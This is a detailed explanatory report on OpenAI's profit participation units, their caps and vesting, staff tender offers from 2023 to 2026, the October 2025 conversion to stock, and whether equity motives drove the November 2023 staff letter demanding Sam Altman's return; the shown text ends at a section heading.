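# OpenAI's profit participation units, employee equity and tender offers

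## How OpenAI paid its staff in profit participation units

From 2019 to October 2025, OpenAI paid its employees partly in profit participation units (PPUs). Each unit gave its holder a right to a share of the future profits of OpenAI's for-profit arm. PPUs took the place of the stock or stock options that most technology start-ups offer. Unlike stock or options, PPUs had a limit on how much they could ever pay, and employees could in practice turn them into cash only in a tender offer, a sale that OpenAI arranged at one set price within a fixed window.

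Commentators disagree about two questions that depend on the exact terms of the units. The first is how far the units' value explains the letter of November 2023, in which nearly all of the staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned and Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, returned. The second is whether the units weakened or strengthened employees' incentives to act on worries about safety.

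### Why a nonprofit set up a for-profit arm

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shares to give to staff. Altman testified in court that in the early days he gave employees equity interests he held, worth "a multiple of" the $3.75 million he had donated, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a different arrangement in a post titled *OpenAI LP*. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the founders, wrote that the company would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and "attracting and retaining talented people". They knew of no legal form that would let them raise that much and still serve the mission, so they created a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit and called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up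 to a limit, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it wanted to offer staff "startup-like equity". The partnership employed about 100 people at the time, most of OpenAI's workforce.

All investors and employees signed an agreement that the partnership's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first, even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake. The operating agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), the company through which staff held their interest, opens with a blunter warning that the company "may never make a profit", has no obligation to make one, and may put all of its cash flow back into research without owing its members anything.

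In the Stanford eCorner talk *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (April 2023), Sutskever compared the result to a bond. Like a borrower, OpenAI owed its investors and employees a finite sum, and it would become a nonprofit again once it had paid them.

### The caps and the order of payment

Investors in OpenAI's first round, in 2019, could receive at most 100 times their investment. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, and it negotiated the cap with each partner in advance. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, corrects the common misreading that a formula tied the multiple to the company's valuation. The post quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investors. It also cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. If that increase compounded, it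 would roughly double a cap in four years.

The clearest account of who would be paid first comes from deal documents that Fortune (2023) saw while Microsoft was negotiating a $10 billion investment. "First close partners" would recover their principal before anyone else. Fortune could not tell whether this meant the earliest backers, Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation, or some later group. After that, 75% of profits would go to Microsoft until it had recovered its total investment of about $13 billion. Microsoft could then collect profits up to a cap of $92 billion. A second Fortune article that month (2023) added the two figures and put Microsoft's full entitlement at $105 billion. A $92 billion profit on $13 billion is about seven times the investment, which fits Altman's "single digits". Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports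 that the $92 billion figure also appears in Microsoft planning papers that came out in court.

All this was a long way from producing cash. The documents showed OpenAI expecting to lose more than $508 million in 2022.

OpenAI also announced in 2019 that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the mission. OpenAI expressly included decisions about payouts to investors and employees. The board had eight members in March 2019, so at most three could hold stakes. Three directors were employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever), and Hoffman's foundation was an investor.

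Altman took no direct stake in OpenAI. He initially made that choice to keep a majority of the board independent, according to *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023). He kept a small indirect interest through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. The other founders held capped equity, Sutskever said in his 2023 talk. Unlike Altman, the employees who signed the staff letter prompted by his dismissal generally held units.

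### One grant, from offer to cash

OpenAI's job offers stated the value of a candidate's units in dollars. According to the pay-data website Levels.fyi, as cited in Raines's *OpenAI isn't selling equity*, OpenAI based this value on the latest price that outside investors had paid employees for their units. Candidates paid nothing for the grant. Legally, new employees received units in Aestas Management Company, LLC, which held matching units in Aestas, LLC.

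Grants vested, meaning they became the employee's own, over four years. Under the Aestas agreement, a quarter vested on the first anniversary and the rest in equal monthly steps over the next three years, though the company could agree different terms with anyone. For a grant worth $2 million at the offer price, $500,000 would vest on the first anniversary and about $41,700 each month after that. In April 2025 OpenAI cut the wait for the first vesting from twelve months to six for new hires, and it dropped the wait altogether that December, after the units had become stock, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025).

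Vested units were still hard to sell. A holder could not transfer them without the company's consent, and the agreement made any unauthorized transfer void. It also barred transfers that would create something like a public market in the units or push the number of recorded holders above 2,000, since either could bring new tax or securities obligations. The remaining way to sell was through a tender offer. OpenAI GP, the managing entity that the nonprofit controlled, decided when to hold one, at what price, how many units could change hands, and who could sell and buy.

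Sellers also had to meet a holding period. In the December 2024 tender offer, they could sell only units issued more than two years earlier, according to one unnamed source cited in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024). People discussing the units online in late 2023 already assumed a two-year lock. The agreement's clause on tender offers sets no such period, so the manager seems to have imposed the rule under its general power over eligibility. Two years after the grant, the employee in the example would have vested half of it. If the price had tripled by then and the company held a sale, that half would sell for $3 million. Faster vesting would not have let the employee sell any sooner, because the two years ran from the date of issue.

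Employees who left lost their unvested units, and until OpenAI changed its policy in 2024, they could lose vested units as well. The company also had the right to buy a former employee's units for cash at fair market value.

Unit holders could also receive a share of OpenAI's profits, which gave the units their name. For that to happen, OpenAI had to earn a profit, pay the claims that came first, and choose to distribute cash that it was free to reinvest.

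### What a unit could pay

With a cap, the most that a vested holding could bring is:

payoff = units × min(current price, cap multiple × grant price)

Levels.fyi reported a cap multiple of ten. Its example was an offer with $2 million of PPUs, which could pay at most $20 million. A unit gains value like a share until it reaches the cap, after which the holder gains nothing from further growth. Suppose, for illustration, that the grant price was $100, so the employee received 20,000 units, all now vested. They would bring $5 million at a price of $250 and $20 million at $1,000. At $1,500 they would still bring $20 million, while the same number of uncapped shares would bring $30 million.

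The usual forms of employee equity differ from this in what the holder owns as well as in the ceiling.

| Instrument | What the holder has | Cost to the holder | Upside | If the company never makes a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Part ownership | Often nothing, if the employer grants it | No limit | Can still sell after a listing or in a takeover |
| Stock option | A right to buy stock at a fixed price | The fixed price, on exercise | No limit above the fixed price | As for stock, after exercise |
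| Restricted stock unit (RSU) | A promise of stock on vesting | Nothing | No limit | As for stock, after delivery |
| PPU | A right to a share of future profits | Nothing | Capped, reportedly at ten times grant value | Mainly a sale to someone who still expects a profit |

Raines points out that Uber listed its shares without ever having made a profit, and its stock still had value, but he argues that PPUs in a company that never earns a profit have "zero intrinsic value". That is a little too strong, because the Aestas agreement also provides for distributions if the company dissolves, and a holder might have received something then. But he is right about where the price came from, since in 2024, when OpenAI was on course to lose as much as $5 billion, a unit was worth what an investor would pay for the chance of profits much later.

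*A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a brochure from Aspiriant, a wealth adviser that seeks OpenAI staff as clients, describes PPUs as typically producing capital gains when sold, while newer RSUs may be taxed as ordinary income. The tax treatment of PPUs was uncertain because it depended largely on whether the law treated a unit as a partnership interest or as pay. OpenAI (2024) expressly made no representation about tax in its exit papers.

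### How firm the evidence is

The cap on employees' returns is one of the better-established facts about the units. OpenAI announced it in 2019, and Sutskever repeated it four years later, but neither said how high the cap was for staff.

Levels.fyi is the only source for the cap's multiple of ten. The site appears to have relied on offers made to candidates, which are good evidence of what OpenAI was telling recruits in 2023 but weaker evidence of what everyone else's contracts provided. It described the cap as the current one. Raines, who quotes the site at length, mentions a cap on employees' returns but gives no multiple. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, which draws on public statements and press reports, describes the workings of employee equity as unclear. The Aestas agreement's clauses on vesting, transfers and tender offers give no multiple either, though a limit on payouts would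 more likely appear in its rules on distributions.

The multiple may also have varied among staff. Sutskever said that the earlier a person joined, the higher the cap, and that it fell as the company succeeded. He did not distinguish between employees and investors, so his answer is not conclusive, but it suggests that the tenfold cap applied only to recruits from one period and that people who joined in 2019 may have had a higher one.

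It is even less clear how the cap worked in a sale. Levels.fyi reported that all PPUs carried the same price. Yet a unit granted early, at a low price, would be closer to its cap than a recent one, and under the agreement a unit's economic terms passed to the buyer by default, so an investor should have paid less for the older unit. According to Fortune's documents, the venture capitalists buying staff units in early 2023 had a combined cap of $150 billion. At ten times cost, that would mean $15 billion of purchases, more than half of OpenAI's valuation of about $27 billion at the time. Either the buyers received much more generous caps than the staff, or the $150 billion covered other holders too. The formula above is therefore best read as the seller's side of the deal, as OpenAI presented it to recruits.

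The holdings that Goldman's 2024 article calls "restricted stock units" were probably profit participation units, and the article or her source used a more familiar term. Restricted stock units would mean that OpenAI had already moved to ordinary equity, but almost all the other evidence suggests it had not. The Information, reporting on the tender offer that closed in 2023, described employee profit units as "essentially, rights to future OpenAI profits". OpenAI's exit papers from 2024 refer to units in Aestas Management Company and to "Unit Grant Agreements". Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati reported in *What OpenAI’s Governance Reversal Means* that the company was still planning in May 2025 to switch "profit-sharing units" to stock. And because the two-year rule applied to the sale that Goldman covered, the holdings in it dated from 2022 or earlier.

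The instrument seems to have stayed the same until the recapitalization of October 2025, when the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out, and uncapped stock replaced the units. It is unknown whether the cap multiple changed for successive groups of employees before then. A tenfold cap would have mattered most to the longest-serving staff. OpenAI's valuation rose a little under sixfold, from about $27 billion in early 2023 to $157 billion in October 2024, so, leaving dilution aside, someone who joined at the start of that period would still not have reached the cap.

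## Staff share sales from 2023 to 2026 and the conversion to stock

Current and former OpenAI employees sold more than $16 billion of units and stock between 2021 and August 2026. Most of that came in two sales, one of $6.6 billion in October 2025 and one of about $7 billion in August 2026. According to The Information, earlier sales, from 2021 to apparently the spring of 2025, totaled nearly $3 billion. Until the recapitalization of October 28, 2025, staff were almost certainly selling profit participation units, though press reports usually call what they sold "shares".

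| Sale | Buyer | Valuation | Amount sold | Who could sell | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Venture capital investors | About $27 billion | Unknown | Some of about 400 staff | Unknown |
| February 2024 | Investors led by Thrive Capital | $86 billion | Unknown | Employees, on unknown terms | Unknown |
| Late 2024 | SoftBank | $157 billion | $1.5 billion to $1.6 billion | About 400 current and former staff with units issued more than two years earlier | $10 million |
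| Spring 2025 (apparently) | SoftBank | Unknown | About $240 million | A small group of current and former staff | Unknown |
| October 2025 | Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX, T. Rowe Price | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Current and former staff, after two years | $30 million |
| August 2026 | OpenAI itself | $852 billion | About $7 billion | Current and former staff | Unknown |

Nearly all of these figures come from unnamed people who described the deals to reporters.

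### The sales before October 2025

OpenAI began arranging the first of these sales in the fall of 2022, during talks with Microsoft about a much larger investment. The Information reported that the sale had closed but could not learn its size.

By October 2023 OpenAI was negotiating another employee share sale at a valuation of $86 billion, more than three times the earlier one, though the terms could still change (Tan, Ludlow and Miller, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI is in talks to sell employee shares*, 2023). Altman's dismissal the following month put the deal in doubt, and it did not close until February 2024, at the same valuation (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation*, 2024).

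The size of the Thrive sale is unknown, but The Information's running total of nearly $3 billion in staff sales sets a rough ceiling on it. SoftBank's two purchases account for at least $1.7 billion of that total, which leaves at most about $1.25 billion for all staff sales from 2021 to February 2024, including the early 2023 sale.

SoftBank's purchase in late 2024 is much better documented. SoftBank offered $210 a share for up to $1.6 billion of stock, and holders had until December 24 to decide. Goldman's source said that the eligible stock was worth $2 billion in total, or $5 million for the average eligible person, which is half the individual limit. That implies about 400 eligible people. OpenAI had more than 2,000 employees by then, so the two-year rule excluded at least four-fifths of them. If holders offered more than SoftBank wanted, current employees had priority, though OpenAI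 assured former employees that they could sell at least $2 million each. Sharecast News (2025) later put the completed sale at $1.5 billion, which would be about three-quarters of the eligible stock.

### October 2025

OpenAI planned the next sale while competitors, especially Meta, were hiring away its researchers. Fortune (2025) reported in August that staff would sell about $6 billion of stock. Current and former employees who had worked at the company for at least two years could take part, but OpenAI's investors could not sell.

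OpenAI later raised the maximum to $10.3 billion, and staff sold about two-thirds of that. The sale valued the company at $500 billion, up from $300 billion earlier in the year, according to a Reuters source quoted in RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*. Some holders probably kept their units because the price was rising quickly, while others wanted to sell more than the individual limit allowed.

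In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that more than 600 people had sold shares and that about 75 of them had reached the $30 million limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* summarizes the Journal's findings. Those 75 people, about an eighth of the sellers, sold about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. The other 525 or so sold the remaining $4.35 billion, averaging a little over $8 million each, or slightly less if the number of sellers was well above 600.

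OpenAI had tripled the limit from $10 million to $30 million. The Decoder says investors requested the change, while Moneywise's *600 OpenAI employees scored $6.6 billion in a single day* says the old limit had frustrated top researchers. Both explanations could be true, since investors wanted more stock and researchers wanted more cash. Under the old limit, the same 75 people could have sold only $750 million, so the change added at least $1.5 billion to the sale. Even the new limit was too low for some of them, who moved remaining holdings into charitable funds, according to Tech Brew.

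For many sellers this was the first chance to sell since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, because of the two-year holding rule.

The valuation in the Journal's report is doubtful. Business Today's *OpenAI employees cash out billions as AI boom creates new tech millionaires* (2026), which also summarizes the report, gives it as about $400 billion. The figure of $500 billion is more reliable, because Reuters reported it at the time and OpenAI's recapitalization later that month implied the same value.

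### The recapitalization

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the recapitalization was complete. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must by law pursue a stated public purpose as well as its stockholders' interests. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the company.

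Investors and staff exchanged capped claims on profit for ordinary stock, whose value has no cap. The new stock made a public listing possible, so holders might one day sell on an exchange without waiting for OpenAI to arrange a sale. The stock did not give them a direct say in how the company is run, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI completes its restructuring into a for-profit Big Tech goliath* (2025).

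Under OpenAI's official split, the Foundation holds 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Shopifreaks, a trade newsletter that seems to draw on The Information, divides the last group into 26% for employees and 20% for other investors. At a $500 billion valuation, the employees' share would be worth $130 billion, as much as the Foundation's. The newsletter's breakdown is less certain than the official one, and it is unclear whether the 26% for employees includes founders, former employees or stock that OpenAI had set aside for future grants.

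Microsoft's position shows how much removing the caps could be worth. Under the terms in the 2023 deal documents, Microsoft could collect at most $105 billion, and only as OpenAI earned profits. Fortune reported that Microsoft's new stake was worth around $135 billion on the day of the announcement, and the stake could keep rising in value.

The nonprofit gave up the most in the conversion. It had a claim to all profits above the caps, and now it owns about a quarter of the company, with a right to more stock if OpenAI's value reaches a milestone. The old claim could have brought it far more if OpenAI becomes worth many trillions of dollars, but it is probably better off with stock if OpenAI does only moderately well, because it no longer has to wait until the capped holders have been paid. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, examined the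 plan partly for this reason. Neither opposed the final version, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets.

Neither Fortune nor Shopifreaks reports how many shares staff received for each unit when their units became stock, and Taylor's announcement does not mention the units. The ratio matters because units issued at different times may have had different caps. If every unit became one share, the people closest to their caps gained most, since their units could rise little or no further and the shares had no cap. OpenAI could have offset this by giving fewer shares for older units, but there is no evidence that it did.

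### Did the tenfold cap ever limit a sale?

Sale prices are a partial check on the report that staff could receive at most ten times the value of their grants. From early 2023 to October 2025, OpenAI's valuation rose from about $27 billion to $500 billion, or 18.5-fold. The price of a unit rose by less because OpenAI issued new units to investors and staff during that period, which reduced each existing unit's share of the company.

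A rough estimate of this dilution is possible. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion in October 2024, and it sought another $40 billion in 2025, when its valuation reached $300 billion. If it raised the full amount at that valuation, the two rounds together reduced existing holders' share by about 17%:

18.5 × (1 − 6.6/157) × (1 − 40/300) ≈ 15.4

New grants to staff would lower the result further, as would Microsoft's 2023 investment if the $27 billion price did not already reflect it. But the number of units would have had to grow by about 85% to keep the price per unit from rising tenfold, and these two rounds added only about 20%. A unit granted at the early 2023 price was therefore probably worth more than ten times its grant value by October 2025.

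Under the two-year rule, anyone selling in October 2025 had to have held the units since October 2023 or earlier, before the Thrive sale set a higher price. If OpenAI valued grants at the latest price outside investors had paid, as Levels.fyi reported, nearly all the sellers had received their units at the early 2023 price or a lower one. A strict cap of ten times the grant price would have reduced what most of them received. For example, an employee who joined in February 2023 with a $2 million grant would have vested two-thirds of it by October 2025, or $1.33 million at the grant price. A fifteenfold rise would make that worth $20 million, but the cap would limit it to $13.3 million. None of the press accounts of the sale mentions such a reduction.

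The Decoder reported a much larger rise for "early buyers" from seven years ago, whose shares had gained more than a hundredfold. Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender* applies the figure to early grants, which would mean the holders were staff. In 2019, seven years before the Journal's report, even the first outside investors accepted a limit of 100 times their money. The reported gain is therefore above the highest cap that OpenAI announced, and far above a cap of ten.

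These figures could be reconciled if the Journal used a price from after the conversion, when the caps no longer existed, or if the caps applied only to distributions of profit and not to what a buyer could pay for a unit. For the October 2025 sale, the simplest explanation is that the buyers expected the conversion. OpenAI had been planning since at least May to replace the units with stock, and an investor who expected to hold uncapped stock within weeks had little reason to pay less for a unit near its cap. Recruits' contracts may well have included the tenfold cap, but it seems to have stopped mattering at about the time it would have started to limit their gains.

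### Pay and individual stakes after the conversion

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, and totaled 46.2% of the company's revenue. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, takes the average from the Wall Street Journal and compares it with about $250,000, adjusted for inflation, at Google when it went public.

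Most of 2025 fell before the conversion, so the average largely reflects pay in units. It measures what OpenAI granted rather than what employees could spend. Under the two-year rule, nobody hired in 2025 could have sold any of their equity by the end of the year. A few very large grants can also raise an average like this substantially.

In December 2025, OpenAI dropped the waiting period before employees' equity begins to vest, which start-ups have long used to discourage people from leaving early. Walker (2025), who analyzes start-up pay at the equity-management company Carta, infers in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* that OpenAI now considers losing a candidate a bigger risk than someone leaving after six months with a lot of money. Walker adds that OpenAI's stock is far easier to sell than a typical start-up's.

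The largest individual holdings became public in spring 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, or about 3.5% of the company at its $852 billion valuation. He had invested none of his own money, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer asked why he had not given most of the stake to the Foundation, and pointed to a 2017 journal entry in which Brockman had written, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

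Sutskever, who had left in 2024 and founded a competing lab, had a stake worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI researcher, confirmed under cross-examination that his equity was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). Altman still had no direct stake. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

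These disclosures suggest that staff ownership is very unequal. Brockman's holding is worth more than four times what 600 people sold in October 2025. If the reported 26% staff share included founders, Brockman and Sutskever together held roughly a sixth to a fifth of that share.

### The 2026 buyback and the delayed listing

In August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The price matched the $852 billion valuation from March, when OpenAI raised $122 billion. Outside investors had paid the staff in earlier sales, but this time the cash came from OpenAI. The purchase equaled about 6% of the money raised in March and nearly twice the $3.7 billion in cash that OpenAI used in the first quarter of the year.

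The conversion removed the ceiling on employees' returns but did not create a market for their stock. Company-run sales remained their main way to raise cash, and OpenAI had been acting against unauthorized sales, such as private transfers through special-purpose companies. Some employees may have preferred to keep their stock until a listing. 金融界 gives this as a possible reason why staff at Anthropic, a competitor, sold less in 2026 than investors had offered to buy.

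OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Its advisers then offered Altman a choice between waiting until 2027 and listing by the end of 2026 at a lower valuation. According to 金融界, Altman wanted a valuation of at least $1 trillion and called anything less unworkable.

Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told staff in August 2026 that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September, Altman ruled out an immediate listing, saying it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Brockman said at a conference in November that he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).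 That was the most recent public indication of timing as of early December 2026, when OpenAI was still private.

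## Whether equity drove the November 2023 staff letter

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, employees were about two weeks from the deadline of a tender offer at an $86 billion valuation. Three days later, nearly all of them signed a letter threatening to leave unless he came back. Money was probably one of their reasons, as the timing suggests. But around half of the signers, and perhaps as many as two-thirds, had nothing they could sell in that offer, and almost all employees in that position signed.

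### From the dismissal to the revived sale

The board announced on Friday, November 17, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. It also removed Greg Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that evening.

By Saturday the share sale was in doubt. Three former employees who had planned to take part told The Information that they now expected no sale, or one at a lower price. Thrive Capital, the lead buyer, had not yet sent the money and had made clear to OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect its next steps, according to NDTV. Late that night The Information reported in an update that the sale appeared safe, as staff worked to bring Altman and Brockman back.

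The talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday. The board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow them, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

The letter began circulating on Monday, November 20. The signers told the board, "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI." They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them it had positions for everyone. In the passages in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, the signers accuse the directors of lacking competence, judgment and care for the mission and employees, but do not mention equity or the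 sale.

The letter had more than 500 signatures by late Monday morning, New York time, according to Shontell (2023) in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, and more than 700 by early evening, according to Jones (2023) in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed. The Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023).

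OpenAI reinstated Altman late on Tuesday, November 21, and plans for the sale soon resumed. Thrive and other investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. At the end of the month, CNBC (2023) reported that the valuation was still about $86 billion. Employees also gained an extra month to decide, with a new deadline of January 5, 2024, according to HRKatha's *No change in OpenAI's tender offer plan for employees* (2023).

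### The case that money drove the letter

Employees were weeks away from a large payout in a share sale, and the buyers' commitment seemed to depend on Altman. On the day the letter circulated, Shontell wrote that the deal was "as good as dead" without him. Employees could have reached the same conclusion from the press, which had been reporting Thrive's doubts all weekend. The sale recovered quickly after Altman returned, which suggests they would have been right.

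The sums were big enough to matter. $1 billion spread evenly over 770 employees is $1.3 million each. Many employees could not sell, so those who could might have received much more. However, some of the money would probably have gone to former employees and other investors.

Employees also risked little by signing, because they said only that they "may choose to resign", which did not commit them to leaving. If the board gave in, they would keep their jobs and units, and the sale would probably go ahead.

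The investors wanted the same outcome. According to Fortune (2023), Thrive had put nearly $130 million into OpenAI earlier in 2023 at a $29 billion valuation, and after the dismissal OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called Thrive's founder, Joshua Kushner, first. Thrive was soon working for Altman's return. Shontell also understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter, but she named neither the firm nor her source, so this is weak evidence. Even if a firm did help with the wording, that would not explain why 747 people signed.

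### Fear, distrust, loyalty and pressure

Many employees thought OpenAI was about to collapse. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, wrote on X that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern". Executives had given the board the same warning and added that OpenAI's destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Helen Toner, a director, replied in effect that it would be consistent (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). The signers cited the board's position in their letter. Employees who had spent years on the research had reason to be alarmed by that position even if they held no units.

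The board had also said very little about why it removed Altman. Shear, whom it had just appointed, said publicly that it had handled the removal "very badly". According to Fortune (2026), Toner gave a fuller explanation at the Musk trial in 2026, describing a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Some employees might have hesitated to sign the letter if they had heard this in November 2023. Sutskever, who had written a 52-page memo to the independent directors arguing against Altman, said in his deposition that the process was "rushed" and that the board was inexperienced. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, later reconstructed the episode from insiders' accounts. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes her work, says the board failed to persuade either executives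 or employees that he had to go.

Loyalty to Altman is harder to distinguish from pressure to show it. Several employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman replied to many with heart emojis. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them of an "evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. Staff also pressured Sutskever over the weekend to change sides, The Irish Times reported.

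Peer pressure to sign a letter grows with the number of signatures. The first hundred or so employees to sign were taking a position, but once 700 had signed, anyone who hadn't risked standing out. The last couple of hundred signatures are therefore poor evidence of any motive, financial or not.

### The sworn evidence

Several of the people involved testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, gave the clearest account by a signer. She testified that she believed Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". Although the letter threatened a move to Microsoft, Campbell signed it to prevent one. She feared that employees would end up there if Altman didn't return, and she thought Microsoft would care even less about safety, according to Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*.

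Her account is fairly credible. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, and she criticized OpenAI in the same testimony, so she had little reason to make the letter look good. She joined in 2021, so she may also have been among the minority who could sell, though press accounts of her testimony do not mention her equity. But she was one of 747 signers, her team probably cared more about safety than most of the staff did, and she testified two and a half years later.

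Sutskever told the court that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. In his deposition of October 2025, Musk's lawyer had asked him directly whether he was concerned about losing his equity. "I was not concerned," he answered. The lawyer then asked what it had been worth, and Sutskever's own lawyer instructed him not to give a figure. (By the time of the trial it was worth about $7 billion.)

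This answer is weaker evidence than it looks. The question was about Saturday, November 18, two days before he signed, and by Monday the outlook for the company and the sale was much worse. He also still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and he thought it was probably paying his legal fees. His conduct is stronger evidence, because someone mainly concerned with the value of his units would hardly have helped dismiss the chief executive two weeks before a sale at three times the previous price.

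Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, also signed despite serious doubts about Altman. She testified that he had wrongly told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from her. So she and Sutskever cannot have signed because they trusted Altman. They could have signed because they feared OpenAI would collapse or because they wanted to protect their equity, since a collapse would have wiped out both the organization and the value of its units.

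McCauley's deposition was mainly about the board's reasons for firing Altman, and it reveals little about why employees signed the letter. She described repeated crises and a "culture of lying", and said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Her testimony supports the view that the board had a case against him, which makes its failure to explain itself to employees more damaging.

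In May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI in Musk's lawsuit. It focused on the timing of the suit, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the defense had argued that Musk sued after the legal deadline. According to The Standard's *Musks failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*, OpenAI's lawyers had pointed to the letter during the trial as a sign of employees' support for Altman, but the jury did not have to decide what had motivated the staff or whether Altman had been honest with the board. Musk said he would appeal.

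### Did signers expect to lose money?

Unit holders who followed the news that Monday had good reason to expect a loss, because Altman seemed to be going to Microsoft and Thrive had not paid. But there is little direct evidence of what employees thought. The three people who told The Information that they had given up on the sale were former employees, so they had not signed the letter.

Carrying out the threat would also have been expensive for employees. Those who left would have forfeited their unvested units, and their vested units would have been claims on the profits of a company with almost no staff. So the letter made financial sense only if signers expected the board to give in or Microsoft to compensate them.

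People sometimes act against their own financial interests. Todor Markov, a former employee, took part in a 2025 court filing against OpenAI in the Musk case. He told Fortune (2025) that "a large fraction of my life's savings are in OpenAI equity" and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. He is a single, self-selected example and had already left the company, but his example shows why evidence that signers expected a loss would not prove they signed because of it.

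Employees' internal messages from November 17 to 20 would be the best evidence of whether equity drove the letter. If the employees discussed the tender offer constantly, the financial explanation would be much stronger. The sale documents would show whether Thrive had the right to withdraw or lower its price, and OpenAI's records would show how many employees had already asked to sell.

### Would Microsoft have made them whole?

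The letter mentioned Microsoft's assurance of "positions", which is not the same as payment for units, and the assurance was reportedly only verbal. Other employers were also competing for the staff. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries. Few signers were probably worried about finding work, but a matching salary would not have replaced several years of units in a company whose valuation had just tripled.

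What a signature meant depends on whether Microsoft was ready to replace everything employees would lose by leaving, including the cash they expected from the tender offer. If it was, the threat to leave was believable, because they would have lost almost no money by going. But money would also have given them little reason to insist on Altman's return to OpenAI, since they would have been paid either way. If Microsoft was offering only jobs and salaries, employees with large holdings had a strong financial reason to demand his return and an equally strong one not to follow him to Microsoft. In that case, the letter was partly a bluff, at least for them.

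Someone signing on Monday probably did not know which of these was true. Microsoft's draft offer letters and internal estimates of hiring costs could show what it was prepared to pay. Judging employees' motives, however, requires knowing what they had heard before they signed, and that would take records of Microsoft's messages to them or to the letter's organizers.

### Did people who could not sell sign as readily?

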